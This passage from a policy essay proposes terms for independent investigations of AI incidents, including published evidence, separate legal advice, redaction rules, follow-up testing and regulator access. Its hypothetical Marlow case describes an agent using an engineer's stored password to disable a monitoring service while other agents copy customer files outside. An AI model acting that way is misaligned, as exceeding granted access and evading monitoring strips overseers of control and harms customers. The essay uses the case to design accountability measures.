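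Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, had warned about this that September in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can learn from it, scientists outside the industry can disagree with it, and everyone can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She also thought it too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove.

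Her last point applies less to incidents, where investigators can establish what an agent did and who knew about it. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is also more persuasive for a study of how to speed up AI research than for an investigation of a failure. When a developer has a good reason to withhold something important, it could let a second qualified group read the full report and publish a short opinion on whether the public version is fair. This would cost more and expose the secrets to more people, but readers would no longer have to rely on one group's judgement.

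### Legal advice on a separate track

A developer facing lawsuits needs confidential legal advice, but the lawyers who give it should have no control over the public investigation. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI mixed the two purposes. If they are kept separate, the lawyers can use the investigators' facts but cannot edit the report, and the developer cannot quote its lawyers' private conclusions to reassure the public.

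Running two tracks costs more, and the company's lawyers would probably object that the investigators were preparing the other side's case. They would be partly right, but the other side can already demand the underlying facts, and General Motors published a damaging report without losing protection for its lawyers' interview notes.

### Checking the repairs

A good report achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Chemical Safety Board tracked BP's progress for years after the Texas City explosion, but an investigator hired by a company usually stops work once the report is finished. The agreement should require the developer to respond publicly to each recommendation within sixty days and to bring the investigators back after six months to test the fixes.

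By then the developer may have replaced the model and could call the second visit a waste of time. The investigators should therefore recreate the conditions of the incident and test whichever model the developer is using. Finding the same weakness in a new model would be important.

### A worked example

Marlow, a hypothetical AI developer, uses AI agents in its research. On June 2, it tells one of them to speed up a slow training job. The agent uses an engineer's stored password to switch off a monitoring service, which stays off for nine hours. During that time, other agents copy three customers' files to an outside storage account. Marlow's staff discover this on June 11. In March, an engineer reported that a different agent had tried to switch off the same service, and a manager closed the report without acting on it.

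Marlow wants an outside investigation. The table sets out the terms that its lawyers might draft first, and a revised version.

| Term | Marlow's first offer | Revised terms |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The general counsel hires a security firm | A retired judge picks a group from a list that Marlow published in January |
| Pay | A fixed fee, half of it due when Marlow accepts the report | Hourly fees up to a published limit, and no other paid work from Marlow for two years |
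| Scope | What did the agent do on June 2? | Why did it happen, and could it happen again? The investigators may widen the scope if they publish their reasons |
| Records | Marlow supplies the relevant transcripts | Marlow preserves all transcripts, logs, weights and training records from June 11, and the investigators check for gaps |
| Models | No access | The investigators choose tests, which Marlow's staff run in a sealed environment |
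| Interviews | A company lawyer attends | No manager or company lawyer attends, and an outsider reviews any punishment of a witness for cooperating |
| Publication | Marlow may publish a summary | The investigators publish on October 1, with one possible delay of sixty days |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Only security flaws, personal data and listed trade secrets, with a statement of what is missing and whether it matters |
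| Legal advice | The firm works under Marlow's lawyers | The lawyers work separately and cannot edit the report |
| Remedies | None | Marlow replies within sixty days, and the investigators test the repairs after six months |

The two versions would answer very different questions.

| Question | First offer | Revised terms |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do on June 2? | Probably | Yes, apart from any gaps in the records |
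| Had other agents tried the same thing? | No | Yes, if the records survive |
| Who closed the March report, and why? | No | Probably, if the manager will talk |
| Did training reward agents for avoiding the monitor? | No | Perhaps |
| Would the same model do it again? | No | Yes, for the conditions tested |
| Did Marlow's repairs work? | No | Partly, after six months |
| What happened to the customers' files afterwards? | No | Only if the storage company cooperates |
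| Does Marlow owe the customers money? | No | No, that is for a court |

Under the first offer, the firm could accurately report that the agent had exceeded its instructions and that Marlow's staff had restored the monitoring service. Marlow could publish those two findings, and customers would conclude that the incident had come without warning. Under the revised terms, the investigators would probably find the March report within days, because they could search for earlier attempts and speak privately to the engineer who wrote the report.

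Marlow would find the revised terms unpleasant to sign in June, with customers already threatening to leave. They would be easier to adopt in January, before the company knew whom an investigation might embarrass. Customers, insurers or investors could also require the terms in their own contracts with Marlow, which would give outsiders the right to enforce them.

### What regulators and the public need

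A regulator or prosecutor with subpoena power could force the storage company to open its records and a manager who had resigned to answer questions, which no contract between Marlow and its investigators could do. Regulators should receive the full report, a list of every redaction, the preserved records and the investigators' notes on what they could not obtain, so that the regulators' own experts can repeat the important tests.

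Regulators can often agree to keep findings confidential. An agency can read about an unrepaired flaw or a training method without publishing it, and a developer will share more if it trusts the agency to keep real secrets. Sharing a technical investigation that lawyers don't control also carries little risk of waiving legal privilege, since it contains no legal advice to protect.

The public needs a published report that explains in plain language what happened, why, who was harmed and how sure the investigators are, because few people would read 1,300 transcripts or could do much with them. Readers also need to know who chose and paid the investigators, what the investigators were not allowed to examine, and the reason for each important omission. That reason has to be more specific than "confidential business information." If it is "This passage describes a flaw that other companies have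 not yet repaired," readers know what kind of secret it is and have some idea when the developer could release it.

Confidential reporting to a regulator can also give a company an excuse to tell the public less. Under SB 53, for example, a developer could truthfully say it had informed the authorities while its customers learned almost nothing. A regulator that has the full report should compare it with the public version and promptly say if the public version is misleading. The Cyber Safety Review Board failed to do this with Microsoft's blog post.
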